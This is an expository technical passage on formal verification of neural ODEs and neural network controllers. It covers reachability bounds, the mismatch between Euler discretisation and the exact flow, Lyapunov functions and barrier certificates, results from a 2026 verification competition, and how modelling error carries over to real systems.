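TNODEV's bounds generalise a fact about one-dimensional flows. Trajectories on a line never cross, so the two that start at the ends of an interval enclose all the others. In several dimensions, the tool follows the lower and upper corners of a box. Where a larger $y$ makes $x$ fall faster, it uses the upper bound on $y$ to compute the lower bound on $x$. This turns an equation with $n$ coordinates into one with $2n$, which the tool solves once. For the rotating square, the box's widths satisfy $w_x'=w_y$ and $w_y'=w_x$, so they grow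 as $e^{t}$ and reach 535 times their original size after a full turn. Boxing the square ever more often gives the same factor in the limit.

On a nonlinear two-dimensional spiral, TNODEV computed an enclosure 14 times faster than NNV 2.0, which incorporates NNVODE's methods, and 83 times faster than CORA, a zonotope-based tool. Its enclosure was about four times as wide as either of theirs. Splitting can compensate for the extra width. When TNODEV chose which side to split by combining the side's width with its influence on the dynamics, it proved the specification for a 12-dimensional cartpole model in 56 seconds and 63 rounds of splitting. Always splitting the widest side took 2,037 rounds.

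Sayed and colleagues also compared the two tools, without splitting, on MNIST classifiers that each contain one linear neural ODE. Every pixel could change by half a grey level, or 0.5/255.

| Coordinates in the neural ODE | Tool | Proved robust, of 50 images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 676 | NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 |
| 676 | TNODEV (fast mode) | 29 | 2.20 |
| 1,690 | NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 |
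| 1,690 | TNODEV (fast mode) | 30 | 0.83 |

NNV 2.0 proves more because star sets represent the linear flow exactly, while TNODEV puts a box around the result. The large number of coordinates is possible only because these equations are linear. The nonlinear examples had at most 12 dimensions. The preprint *Iterated Narrow Networks* proves worst-case hardness even for discretised neural ODEs with five coordinates.

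TNODEV's claim to soundness also needs a qualification for nonlinear models. The theory shows that the exact solution of the doubled equation encloses every trajectory, but the tool only approximates that solution with an ordinary numerical solver. A strict proof would also have to enclose the solver's error, as the Taylor calculation above does.

### When steps and flow disagree

Bournez (2026), in *One Polynomial Field for Every Euler Step and the Flow*, uses the equation $z'=1-2z$, starting from 0, to show how different the results of Euler steps and the flow can be. An Euler step of length 1 replaces $z$ with $1-z$, so the value alternates between 0 and 1 forever. With steps of length ½, the value reaches ½ after one step and stays there. The flow rises towards ½ without reaching it.

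A safety proof for the flow therefore need not apply to the steps. For example, the flow from 0 satisfies the specification "the state never exceeds ½", but the first unit step violates it. The steps can also be safe when the flow is not. If the unsafe states are those between 0.2 and 0.3, the flow passes through them, while steps of length ½ jump over them.

A differential equation can be designed so that its exact solution and its Euler steps carry out the same computation. Bournez constructs polynomial equations for which this holds with steps of any length up to 1, even when the length varies. He does not claim it for an arbitrary equation that works with unit steps, and trained networks are not designed this way.

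One can instead bound the disagreement for a particular network. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, compare the output of a neural ODE at time 1 with that of a single residual layer with the same $F$. By Taylor's theorem, the difference is

$$\varepsilon=\tfrac12F'(z)F(z)$$

at some unknown state $z$ along the trajectory. Their method encloses all the states that the neural ODE can pass through and then bounds this expression over all of them. If the residual layer's reachable set, enlarged by the error set, lies inside the safe set, then the neural ODE is safe too. Reversing the sign of the error gives a proof in the other direction.

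For $z'=1-2z$ and the starting value 0, the expression equals $2z-1$. The trajectory stays between 0 and 0.433 up to time 1, so the error lies between −1 and −0.134. The residual layer returns 1, so the neural ODE's output must lie between 0 and 0.866. The actual output is about 0.432. The interval is valid even though the layer's output is more than twice the correct value, but it is wide.

The argument has a small gap when the state has several coordinates, because Taylor's theorem may then give a different $z$ for each coordinate. The error still lies in every convex set that contains all the values of the expression. Sayed and colleagues use a box, which is convex, so the gap does not affect their experiment.

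That experiment used a five-dimensional neural ODE with tanh neurons. No coordinate of the error exceeded 0.064. An earlier bound, which multiplies the largest error by $(e^{L}-1)/L$ with $L=3.62$, gave 0.64 in every direction. Its error set had about 16 million times the volume of the new bound's set and was too large to prove the safety specification, which the new bound proved for both models. It is less clear how much work the method saves in practice, because it begins by enclosing the neural ODE's trajectories up to time 1, and that enclosure already contains the final states to be checked. The method may still help if a rough enclosure is enough to bound the error but too loose to prove safety directly.

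### Which model did training produce?

Training adjusts the weights until the solver's output is right and never uses the exact flow, so the weights may come to depend on the solver's errors. Suppose a model has to turn every number into its negative, and training uses one Euler step of length 1. The function $F(z)=-2z$ is then a perfect solution. With two steps of length ½, the same model returns 0 for every input. With more and shorter steps, the output has the wrong sign. No one-dimensional flow can do this task, so a more accurate solver gives worse answers.

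Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020), in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?*, found the same effect in trained classifiers. They trained neural ODEs with various step lengths on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two artificial datasets, and tested each model with other solvers. Models trained with long steps lost accuracy sharply when a more precise solver replaced the original. In a two-dimensional example, the computed trajectories even crossed. Below a critical step length, which differed between datasets, switching to a solver that was at least as precise no longer mattered. This critical length was greater for a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which is more accurate than Euler's method at the same step length.

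Accuracy with the training solver did not clearly depend on the step length, so it did not reveal when a model depended on its solver. Ott and colleagues therefore suggest a check during training. After every 50 updates, their program compares accuracy on one batch under the current solver and a more precise one, and shortens the step if accuracy drops. Because the check uses only samples, it can reveal that a model depends on its solver but cannot prove that it doesn't.

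*Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) found that the choice of solver made little difference to gradients or training in a simple setting. It warns that this may not hold for stiff equations, in which some parts of the state change much faster than others.

For a classifier, it makes sense to verify the program that people will run, including its solver. *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (2023) does this with a system called GAINS. If the solver takes fixed steps, the program is an ordinary deep network, and the bounds from earlier sections apply. Adaptive solvers are harder to verify because they estimate their own error and use it to adjust the size of the next step, so two nearly identical inputs can lead to different sequences of steps.

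GAINS uses a solver that can choose only from a discrete set of step lengths. For a set of inputs, GAINS bounds the solver's error estimate and works out whether the solver could accept the step, shorten it or lengthen it. It records the possibilities in a graph whose nodes are pairs of a time and a step length. Different sequences of steps that reach the same pair share a node, so the verifier doesn't have to examine each sequence separately. It then passes interval or linear bounds along the graph. The resulting proof covers the solver's output rather than the flow, so it needs no allowance for discretisation error. If the equation describes a physical system, this isn't enough, because the proof needs to cover the flow.

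### Training as steps along a flow

Gradient descent is also a case of Euler's method. If $w$ is the list of a network's weights and $\ell(w)$ is the training loss, gradient descent with step $h$ replaces $w$ by $w-h\nabla\ell(w)$. This is an Euler step for the equation $w'=-\nabla\ell(w)$, called gradient flow. The loss never rises along gradient flow, because its rate of change is $-|\nabla\ell(w)|^2$.

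For the quadratic loss $\tfrac12cw^2$ with curvature $c>0$, gradient flow gives $w(t)=e^{-ct}w(0)$ and always converges to the minimum. Gradient descent with step size $h$ multiplies $w$ by $1-hc$ at every step. It converges if $hc<2$, alternates between two values if $hc=2$, and diverges if $hc>2$. The equation $z'=1-2z$ is the gradient flow of $(z-\tfrac12)^2$, which has curvature 2, so unit steps give $hc=2$ and alternate forever. With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction, and the largest curvature, called the sharpness, determines whether gradient descent is stable.

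The loss of a neural network is not quadratic, and its sharpness changes during training. The best-known guarantees concern very wide networks. A model with only two weights, $x$ and $y$, shows how they work. It outputs $xy$ and should output 1, so its error is $r=xy-1$ and its loss is $r^2/2$. Gradient flow gives $x'=-ry$ and $y'=-rx$, and therefore

$$r'=-(x^2+y^2)\,r.$$

The error shrinks exponentially as long as $x^2+y^2$ stays above some positive number. For a network with many training examples, a matrix called the neural tangent kernel takes the place of $x^2+y^2$, and its smallest eigenvalue has to stay positive.

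Width helps because it keeps this matrix nearly constant. If we replace the model with $m$ pairs of weights and output $f=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum x_iy_i$, the error $r$ satisfies $r'=-Kr$, where $K=\tfrac1m\sum(x_i^2+y_i^2)$ and $K'=-4rf/m$. With 10,000 pairs, $K$ changes 10,000 times more slowly than with one pair for the same output and error, so the error is almost gone before $K$ changes much. Marion and colleagues use a related argument for deep residual networks. If the error shrinks as $e^{-\mu t/2}$, the total distance the weights travel is at most a constant times $2/\mu$, which under suitable conditions keeps them in the region where the error shrinks.

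Simon Du and others proved in 2018 that gradient descent with a small enough step drives the training loss of a wide two-layer ReLU network to zero. Their theorem requires a width that grows with the sixth power of the number of training examples. For 1,000 examples, the required width is $10^{18}$ times a constant. The result guarantees that the network fits its training data, but not that it gives correct answers or meets any specification on other inputs.

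Typical training runs violate the stability condition that such proofs rely on. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of networks during gradient descent on the full training set. Sharpness usually rose to $2/h$ and then stayed at or slightly above it. Training should then have diverged according to the quadratic calculation, but the loss fluctuated over short periods and continued to fall over longer ones.

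The two-weight model shows how training can correct itself. Gradient flow keeps $x^2-y^2$ constant, so from $x=4$ and $y=0$ it ends at a solution with sharpness $\sqrt{16^2+4}\approx16.1$. Gradient descent with $h=0.13$ is stable only up to a sharpness of $2/h\approx15.4$, so it overshoots near that solution. Each step also multiplies $x^2-y^2$ by exactly $1-h^2r^2$, so overshooting moves the weights towards flatter solutions. The loss rises from 0.50 to 0.68 in the first three steps, then falls to zero at a solution with sharpness about 13.6. In larger networks, training keeps raising the sharpness again, so it hovers near the limit instead of settling well below it.

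Gradient flow is a poor model of this stage of training, since it has no oscillations to hold the sharpness down. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen et al., 2024) derives a different equation, called a central flow, for the path of the weights with the oscillations averaged out. It adds the average effect of the oscillations, which pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. In the paper's experiments, central flows accurately predicted long stretches of training for several kinds of network. The derivation is informal, however, and there is no proved bound on how far an actual run may stray from the central flow.

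## Proofs for all time: Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The tubes of the previous section stop at some final time, and extending them forever would take infinitely many steps. Induction avoided this problem for the running-maximum network because we only had to show that no single step could take the state above 1. Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates avoid it for differential equations. Both are functions of the state, and proving how such a function changes at each state removes the need to follow every trajectory.

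Engineers use them mainly for closed loops, in which a controller and the system it controls act on each other over time. A small example is

$$x'=x+u,\qquad u=-2\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-1\bigr).$$

Without control ($u=0$), the state moves away from 0 exponentially. The controller is a ReLU network with two hidden neurons that pushes the state back. Between −1 and 1 it computes $u=-2x$, so $x'=-x$. For $x>1$ its output stays at −2, so $x'=x-2$, and for $x<-1$ it stays at 2, so $x'=x+2$.

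### Lyapunov functions

Let $V=x^2$. By the chain rule, $V'=2xx'$, which gives

$$V'=-2x^2\ \text{ if } |x|\le 1,\qquad V'=2|x|\,(|x|-2)\ \text{ if } |x|>1.$$

This is negative for every nonzero $x$ with $|x|<2$, so from any such state the system settles at 0. If $|x|$ starts above 2, the excess $|x|-2$ grows as $e^t$, so the state moves ever further from 0. The guarantee is therefore local, and no other choice of $V$ could extend it. The set of starting states from which a system settles at its rest point is called the region of attraction. Here it is the interval from −2 to 2, excluding the endpoints.

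In general, suppose that $x'=f(x)$ has a rest point at 0. A differentiable function $V$ is a Lyapunov function on a region around 0 if $V(0)=0$ and, for every other $x$ in the region,

$$V(x)>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)<0.$$

The second expression is the rate at which $V$ changes along the trajectory through $x$. It depends only on $x$, so computing it does not require solving the equation. If the set of states with $V\le c$ is bounded and lies inside the region, every trajectory that starts in this set approaches 0.

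The proof begins with the fact that $V$ never rises. The state therefore stays in the set, and $V$ approaches some limit $m\ge 0$. If $m$ were positive, the state would always satisfy $m\le V\le c$, which describes a closed and bounded set without the rest point. On this set, $V'$ has a largest value, which is some negative number $-a$. After a time $c/a$, $V$ would have fallen to zero or below, which contradicts $V\ge m>0$. So $m=0$, and since $V$ is zero only at the rest point, the state approaches it. If the conditions hold everywhere and $V$ grows without limit as the state moves away, the argument works for every $c$, and the system settles from any starting state.

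### Barrier certificates

Often we only need a system to never enter an unsafe state, whether or not it settles. A barrier certificate is a differentiable function $B$ that is negative on every starting state, positive on every unsafe state, and decreasing along the system's trajectories wherever $B=0$.

A trajectory that reached an unsafe state would first pass through $B=0$ at some moment. Since $B$ was negative just before, its rate of change at that moment could not be negative. But the third condition requires that rate to be negative, so no such trajectory exists.

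For the controller above, suppose that the system starts with $|x|\le 1.5$ and that states with $|x|\ge 1.9$ are unsafe. Then $B=x^2-3$ is a barrier certificate. It is at most −0.75 on the starting states and at least 0.61 on the unsafe ones, and at $x=\pm\sqrt3$, where $B=0$, its rate of change over time is about −0.93. The proof only requires $B$ to be decreasing at those two points, whereas a Lyapunov function has to decrease throughout a region.

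The rate has to be strictly negative at the boundary. With $x'=1$ and $B=x^3$, the rate $B'=3x^2$ is zero at the boundary $B=0$, yet every trajectory that starts at a negative $x$ crosses it.

Neither kind of proof covers Euler steps, which can jump over the boundary. An example from Bournez is $z'=-3z$ with starting states $|z|\le\tfrac12$ and unsafe states $|z|\ge 1$. The function $z^2-\tfrac12$ is a barrier certificate for this system, but an Euler step of length 1 goes from $\tfrac12$ to $-1$, which is unsafe.

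Digital controllers raise the same problem in physical systems, because they measure the state only at intervals. Suppose the controller above reads $x$ once every $\tau$ units of time and holds $u$ constant in between. Solving the equation over one period shows that, for $|x|\le 1$, the state is multiplied by $2-e^{\tau}$. If $\tau$ exceeds $\ln 3\approx1.1$, this factor is below −1, so near 0 the state swings back and forth in growing oscillations. The proof with $V=x^2$ is still correct, but it assumes a controller that updates $u$ continuously.

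For a system that moves in steps, $V$ must decrease with each step. If $B\le 0$ at the current state, then $B\le 0$ must also hold at the next, and the proof must cover all states with $B\le 0$, not just those on the boundary. If the controller, the system and the certificate are all networks, one can join them into a single feedforward network that outputs the change in $V$ over one step. Ordinary verifiers can then address the question about all time by analyzing a single pass through this network.

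### Training a network as the certificate

Guessing $x^2$ is easy with one coordinate and a simple controller. For harder systems, researchers train a second network to serve as $V$, often together with the controller. The training program samples states and adjusts the weights to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions at those states. Meeting the conditions at the samples doesn't prove that they hold at the states between them, so a proof also requires searching the whole region for violations.

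Chang and colleagues built such a loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020). A learner proposes a controller and a function $V$, and a falsifier searches for states that violate the conditions. The program adds any counterexamples to the training set, and the learner tries again. The falsifier is a solver for nonlinear constraints that can also prove that no counterexample exists, in which case the loop ends.

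A counterexample can result from a bad controller, a bad $V$ or too large a region, and it doesn't show which. If someone tried to prove that the controller above works for all $|x|\le 3$, the falsifier might return $x=2.5$, where $V=x^2$ rises at a rate of 2.5. Retraining $V$ cannot help, because the state escapes from there. The controller has to push harder, or the region has to be smaller. In other cases the controller is fine and only $V$ is wrong.

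*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) describes a falsifier that uses mixed-integer programming to find the state with the largest violation. Training can then add that state to the examples or use gradient descent to reduce the largest violation directly. This method produced controllers with proved regions of attraction for a pendulum and for two- and three-dimensional models of a quadrotor drone. The controllers outperformed a standard linear controller.

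An exact search for counterexamples at every round takes a lot of time. According to *PolarNet* (2026), searching by gradient descent during training is faster. But this search can miss a violation, so a sound verifier still has to check the final result.

The choice of architecture can take care of some conditions in advance. For any network $g$, the function

$$V(x)=\bigl(g(x)-g(0)\bigr)^2+\varepsilon|x|^2,\qquad \varepsilon>0,$$

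is zero at 0 and positive everywhere else, so only the decrease remains to be proved. PolarNet also ensures that $V$ has a single critical point, meaning a point where its gradient vanishes. At any second critical point, $\nabla V\cdot f$ would be zero and the proof would fail, whatever the controller did.

Many controllers have access to only part of the state. A drone may measure its position but not its speed, for example, so a second network, called an observer, has to estimate the rest. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) note in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* that earlier guarantees for neural Lyapunov control mostly covered controllers with access to the full state. They used recent neural network verifiers to extend the guarantees to controllers that rely on an observer. The proof then has to track the true state and the estimation error together, which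 doubles the number of coordinates if the observer estimates all of them. It also has to include the observer network in the calculation.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) applies certified training to this problem by bounding how far the Lyapunov conditions can be violated over whole boxes of states. It also splits boxes during training, so the resulting networks are suited to verification by branch and bound.

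### Control certificates in the 2026 competition

Two benchmarks in the 2026 verification competition test certificates for closed loops. The first, cersyve, has twelve networks, each of which combines a safety certificate with a controller, the system's dynamics and its safety constraints. The systems have two to six state coordinates. The verifier has to prove that every state the certificate accepts meets the constraints, and that the certificate also accepts the next state. The proof must cover a whole bounded state space, not a small box around one example.

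α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT all settled the twelve instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The time limits averaged about a minute and a half. The benchmark's designers supplied a pre-trained certificate and a fine-tuned one for each control task, so an even split is what one would expect if fine-tuning had repaired the errors. SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, found all six counterexamples but none of the proofs. Bounds without splitting were therefore too loose for regions this large, even though the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

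The second benchmark, lsnc_relu, uses one network with six inputs for a quadrotor restricted to two dimensions. Each of its 80 instances concerns a ring of states with $c_1<V(x)<c_2$. The ring excludes the rest point, where $V'$ is zero, because no bound can show that $V'$ is strictly negative everywhere on a box around that point. A proof for a ring in continuous time shows only that the state eventually reaches $V\le c_1$ and stays there, which is often close enough in practice.

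| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 68 | 12 |
| Vibecheck | 68 | 12 |
| NNV | 0 | 9 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 8 |

Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, can answer such questions quickly, since the time limits averaged under half a minute. No other tool proved anything. The α,β-CROWN team designed the benchmark, but Vibecheck did equally well. The 68 proofs do not establish that the drone is stable, because the rings are random and the conditions fail somewhere in 12 of them. The dynamics are also a small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor, so even a complete proof would apply to the network rather than to the quadrotor itself.

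These results are still encouraging, because a proof for all time took no longer than a proof about a single image. But the systems are small, and Ladner and colleagues report no control certificate in either benchmark for a system with more than six state coordinates.

### Untrusted finders and exact checks

A certificate that passes a sound check is valid no matter how it was found, so the search can use any method, even one that is often wrong.

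For polynomial systems, the most widely used search looks for sums of squares. Take $x'=-x+y$ and $y'=-y$, with $V=x^2+y^2$. Then

$$-V'=2x^2-2xy+2y^2=x^2+y^2+(x-y)^2,$$

which is plainly positive except at the origin. Anyone can check the identity by multiplying out. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, explain why this form is useful. Deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is ever negative is NP-hard, but finding a way to write it as a sum of squares is a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program that solvers handle efficiently. The program can choose the coefficients of $V$ at the same time, so it finds the Lyapunov function and its proof together.

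A sum-of-squares search can miss certificates that exist, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Ahmadi and Parrilo give an example where a system has a polynomial Lyapunov function but the search at the same degree fails. They also prove that when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, a search at some higher degree succeeds if all terms of the system have the same degree, or if the system has two coordinates and a mild extra condition holds.

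Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained a transformer to produce a candidate formula for $V$ from a system of equations. Nobody knows a general method for this task, but training examples are easy to make by choosing $V$ first and then setting $f$ to $-\nabla V$ plus any vector field perpendicular to $\nabla V$. Then $V'=-|\nabla V|^2$, so $V$ falls by construction. The transformer doesn't justify its formula, but the conditions on $V$ and $V'$ can be checked separately. If the check fails, the system may still be stable, because the formula may simply be a bad candidate.

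### Stable systems without simple certificates

Converse theorems from the mid-20th century establish that every stable system has a Lyapunov function, but they are little help in finding one. A typical construction defines $V(x)$ by integrating the squared distance from the rest point along the trajectory from $x$ over all future time. For $x'=-x$, this gives $\int_0^\infty x^2e^{-2t}\,dt=x^2/2$. Computing the integral usually requires already knowing how every trajectory behaves.

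One might still hope that a system with simple equations has a simple Lyapunov function. Linear systems do, since a stable one always has a quadratic $V$. Ahmadi and Parrilo, in joint work with Miroslav Krstic, found that this already fails for

$$x'=-x+xy,\qquad y'=-y.$$

The function $V=\ln(1+x^2)+y^2$ proves that the system is stable from every starting state. With $s=x^2/(1+x^2)$, which lies between 0 and 1, we get $V'=-2s+2sy-2y^2$. Since $2sy\le s^2+y^2\le s+y^2$, $V'$ is at most $-s-y^2$, which is negative except at the origin.

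No polynomial can do the same. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the exact solution,

$$x(t)=x_0\,e^{-t}\,e^{y_0(1-e^{-t})},\qquad y(t)=y_0e^{-t}.$$

From $(10,10)$, $y$ falls to 1 by time $\ln 10$, while $x$ rises to $e^{9}\approx 8{,}103$. More generally, from $(k,k)$ the state passes through $(e^{k-1},1)$. A Lyapunov function must be smaller at the second point than at the first. If $V$ is a polynomial, its value at $(k,k)$ grows no faster than a power of $k$, while its value at $(e^{k-1},1)$ grows exponentially, so the requirement fails for large $k$. (If $V$ does not depend on $x$ along the line $y=1$, the same argument works for another value of $y$.) Ahmadi's thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), contains a proof of this kind, which compares $V$ at just two points. The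 2018 paper extends the result to ratios of polynomials.

In this example, the difficulty arises far from the origin. Closer in, where $y<1$, $x^2+y^2$ is a Lyapunov function. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) presents a stable system of degree seven that has no polynomial Lyapunov function even near its rest point, and no analytic one (one given locally by a power series) either. Networks with tanh neurons compute analytic functions, so they cannot provide an exact certificate around that point.

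Ahmadi and Parrilo conjectured that stable homogeneous systems, whose terms all have the same degree, always have polynomial Lyapunov functions. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026), a recent preprint, gives a cubic counterexample with two coordinates. The 2018 paper on algebraic proofs shows that stable homogeneous systems do have Lyapunov functions that are ratios of polynomials. Even when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, its degree may have to be large. For any given bound, Ahmadi and Parrilo describe a cubic system with two coordinates whose polynomial Lyapunov functions all have a degree above that bound. A failed search at one degree is also weak evidence against a Lyapunov function, since a system may have a homogeneous one of some lower degree and none of the degree tried.

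These obstacles matter less for the proofs engineers usually want. On a ring, meaning a bounded region with a small neighbourhood of the rest point removed, the function from the converse theorem decreases along trajectories at no less than some fixed positive rate. Any polynomial or smooth network that matches the function and its gradient closely enough also decreases there, which is another reason to work with rings.

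For barrier certificates, the same kind of argument requires a safety margin. In an example from Bournez, the worst disturbance gives $z'=z^2/4$, with starting states from −1 to 0 and unsafe states from 1 to 2. The system is safe because a state at or below 0 never becomes positive, so it always stays at least 1 away from the unsafe states. But no barrier certificate exists. It would have to be negative at 0 and therefore, by continuity, at some slightly positive state, and every positive state eventually becomes unsafe (from 0.01, reaching 1 takes 396 units of time). Bournez proves that a certificate exists if the system would remain safe, at a positive distance from the unsafe states, under disturbances twice as large as those certified. His theorem also assumes safety under every Euler step of length up to 1, and the certificate then covers these steps as well as the flow.

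### How long a certificate has to be

Even when a certificate exists, there may be no fast way to find it. Ahmadi and Parrilo prove that deciding stability is NP-hard for systems of cubic polynomials, even when all the coefficients are small. The hardness applies to every method, including those that don't use Lyapunov functions. It is also NP-hard to decide whether trajectories ever leave a ball, or whether any control law can stabilise a system. Vladimir Arnold conjectured that no algorithm can decide stability for polynomial systems. The hard cases in the NP-hardness proofs have many coordinates, so the theorems do not establish how hard these problems are for systems with two or six.

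Bournez constructs a family of safety problems from one polynomial vector field, so the number of coordinates is fixed and only the starting set, a precision setting and the size of the permitted disturbance vary. Deciding which members are safe is PSPACE-complete. Every safe member has a polynomial barrier certificate, and a computer can check a proposed one in polynomial time. Unless NP equals PSPACE, some safe members have only certificates that take more than polynomially many digits to write, because shorter certificates for every safe member would be the short proofs that NP requires. Unless P equals PSPACE, no fixed degree is enough for every safe member, because a program could search for a certificate of fixed degree in polynomial time.

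The family encodes computer programs, and Bournez stresses that his theorem does not rule out short certificates for systems with more structure. One of his own examples is a controller that replaces $Y$ by $Y/2+\tfrac12$ if $Y$ is below ½ and by $Y/2$ if it is above. The value jumps back and forth forever, but two calculations confine it:

$$\left[\tfrac14,\tfrac5{12}\right]\to\left[\tfrac58,\tfrac{17}{24}\right]\subset\left[\tfrac7{12},\tfrac34\right],\qquad \left[\tfrac7{12},\tfrac34\right]\to\left[\tfrac7{24},\tfrac38\right]\subset\left[\tfrac14,\tfrac5{12}\right].$$

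Bournez also builds a differential equation with eleven coordinates that runs this controller, using an internal clock to time the jumps. The two calculations still work for this equation when combined with a general proof that the clock and the other machinery function correctly. A single polynomial certificate for all eleven coordinates also exists. It must have degree at least four and involve the clock, and its coefficients grow as the precision increases. Nobody has yet written down a certificate of low degree.

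## Modelling error: when a network stands in for a real system

Whether the quadrotor certificates in the 2026 competition also hold for a real drone depends on how closely the network in the proof matches the drone's behaviour and how much modelling error the proof tolerates.

### What universal approximation leaves open

Engineers who replace a system with a network often appeal to the universal approximation theorem. Its best-known version concerns networks with one hidden layer, which compute $C\sigma(Ax+b)$. Let $\sigma$ be a continuous function of one number, and let $K$ be a closed and bounded set of inputs. If $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, then for every continuous function $g$ on $K$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there are a number of neurons and weights $A$, $b$ and $C$ such that

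$$|g(x)-C\sigma(Ax+b)|<\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every }x\in K.$$

If $\sigma$ is a polynomial, this fails, because the network can then compute only polynomials of at most the same degree.

For $g(x)=x^2$ on $[0,1]$, a network with ten ReLU neurons is

$$N(x)=0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+0.2\sum_{i=1}^{9}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(x-\tfrac{i}{10}\right).$$

The network $N$ equals $x^2$ at every multiple of 0.1 and joins these points with straight lines. Between neighbouring multiples $a$ and $b$, the error is $N(x)-x^2=(x-a)(b-x)$, which is at most 0.0025.

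The theorem doesn't give the number of neurons needed, which can become very large when there are many inputs. Dividing the range of each of six inputs into ten intervals gives a million cells. The theorem also gives no way to train the network, and it assumes that $g$ is known everywhere on $K$, whereas engineers usually have a finite set of measurements. The version for networks with tight interval bounds has the same gaps. The theorem also doesn't apply outside $K$. For example, at $x=10$, the network above returns 18.1 instead of 100.

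### Carrying a proof over to the real system

Suppose we know that a network $N$ differs from the real function $f$ by at most $\varepsilon$ throughout a region. If every point within $\varepsilon$ of $N(x)$ is an allowed output, then $f(x)$ is allowed too. So a property proved for the network with margin $\varepsilon$ also holds for $f$, as long as the inputs stay in the region.

For a Lyapunov function or barrier certificate, the margin also depends on the gradient. The rate of change of $V$ along the real system is

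$$\nabla V\cdot f=\nabla V\cdot N+\nabla V\cdot(f-N)\;\le\;\nabla V\cdot N+\varepsilon\,|\nabla V|,$$

so the proof carries over wherever $\nabla V\cdot N<-\varepsilon|\nabla V|$.

The controller from the previous section can serve as the model. Its barrier certificate was $B=x^2-3$, and at the boundary $x=\sqrt3$ the model gives $x'=\sqrt3-2\approx-0.268$. The certificate therefore holds for every real system whose rate of change differs from the model's by less than 0.268 at the two boundary points.

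The Lyapunov function $V=x^2$ has no such fixed margin, because the model's rate of change is zero at the rest point. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, $V$ is guaranteed to fall only while $0.001<|x|<1.999$. The real state then approaches the interval from −0.001 to 0.001, but we cannot tell where in that interval it settles, or whether it settles at all if the error varies with time.

### How the error grows over time

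Without a certificate, one has to compare trajectories, and small errors in the rate of change can add up. Let the real state $x(t)$ and the model's state $z(t)$ start at the same point, and let $r$ be the distance between them. Their rates of change differ by at most $\varepsilon$ because the functions differ, and by at most $Lr$ because the states do, where $L$ is the model's Lipschitz constant. Therefore $r'\le\varepsilon+Lr$, which gives

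$$r(t)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{L}\bigl(e^{Lt}-1\bigr).$$

The bound for the error of Euler steps had the same form. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $L=1$, the deviation is at most 0.147 at $t=5$, but the bound at $t=10$ is 22. The deviation reaches this bound, for example, when the real system is $x'=x+0.001$ and the model is $z'=z$, both starting from 0. The model then stays at 0, while the real state reaches 22 at $t=10$. Keeping the deviation below 0.1 until then would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0000045. Making the model ten times more accurate keeps the deviation below a given limit for only about 2.3 more units of time.

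A system contracts at rate $c$ if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$. If the model contracts, the inequality becomes $r'\le\varepsilon-cr$, and

$$r(t)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{c}\bigl(1-e^{-ct}\bigr).$$

For example, the model $z'=-z$ has $c=1$, so with $\varepsilon=0.001$ the deviation stays below 0.001 forever. Its Lipschitz constant is also 1, so the first bound allows a deviation of 22 at time 10.

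Many practical systems cannot contract everywhere because they have more than one stable rest point. Near a boundary between starting points that lead to different rest points, a model can go to the wrong one even if its error is small everywhere. For example, the model $x'=x-x^3$ has stable rest points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. If the real system has an extra 0.001 on the right-hand side, its unstable point is at about −0.001. From a start at −0.0005, the model goes to −1 and the real system goes to 1.

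### Proving the error bound from known equations

The error bound for $x^2$ took one line of algebra. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) automates such proofs for nonlinear differential equations. It replaces known equations with a ReLU network, because the resulting equation is linear on each of the network's regions and efficient tools exist for such systems.

The program trains the network with the same kind of loop as *Neural Lyapunov Control*, except that a counterexample is now a state at which $f$ and $N$ differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Once a solver proves that the region contains none, $\varepsilon$ is a certified bound, and the verifier goes on to analyse

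$$x'=N(x)+d,\qquad |d|\le\varepsilon,$$

where the disturbance $d$ can take any permitted value at any moment. Every trajectory of the original equation in the region is also a trajectory of this one, since one can choose $d=f(x)-N(x)$. If the network model is safe under all disturbances, the original is therefore safe. The reverse does not hold, because an unsafe trajectory of the model may need disturbances that the original never produces.

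Abate and colleagues tested six models over one to two units of time, with networks of 10 to 28 neurons. Flow\*, an established tool that works on the equations directly, was 165 times faster than the network method on a jet engine model and 3.5 times faster on a steam governor. On a third model its bounds diverged before the final time, and it gave no result on the other three. Two of those three have right-hand sides that are not Lipschitz, which violates the assumptions of many verifiers. The network method proved all six models safe. The systems have few coordinates, though, and the short times keep the error from growing much. With $L=1$, the factor $e^{t}-1$ is only 6.4 at $t=2$.

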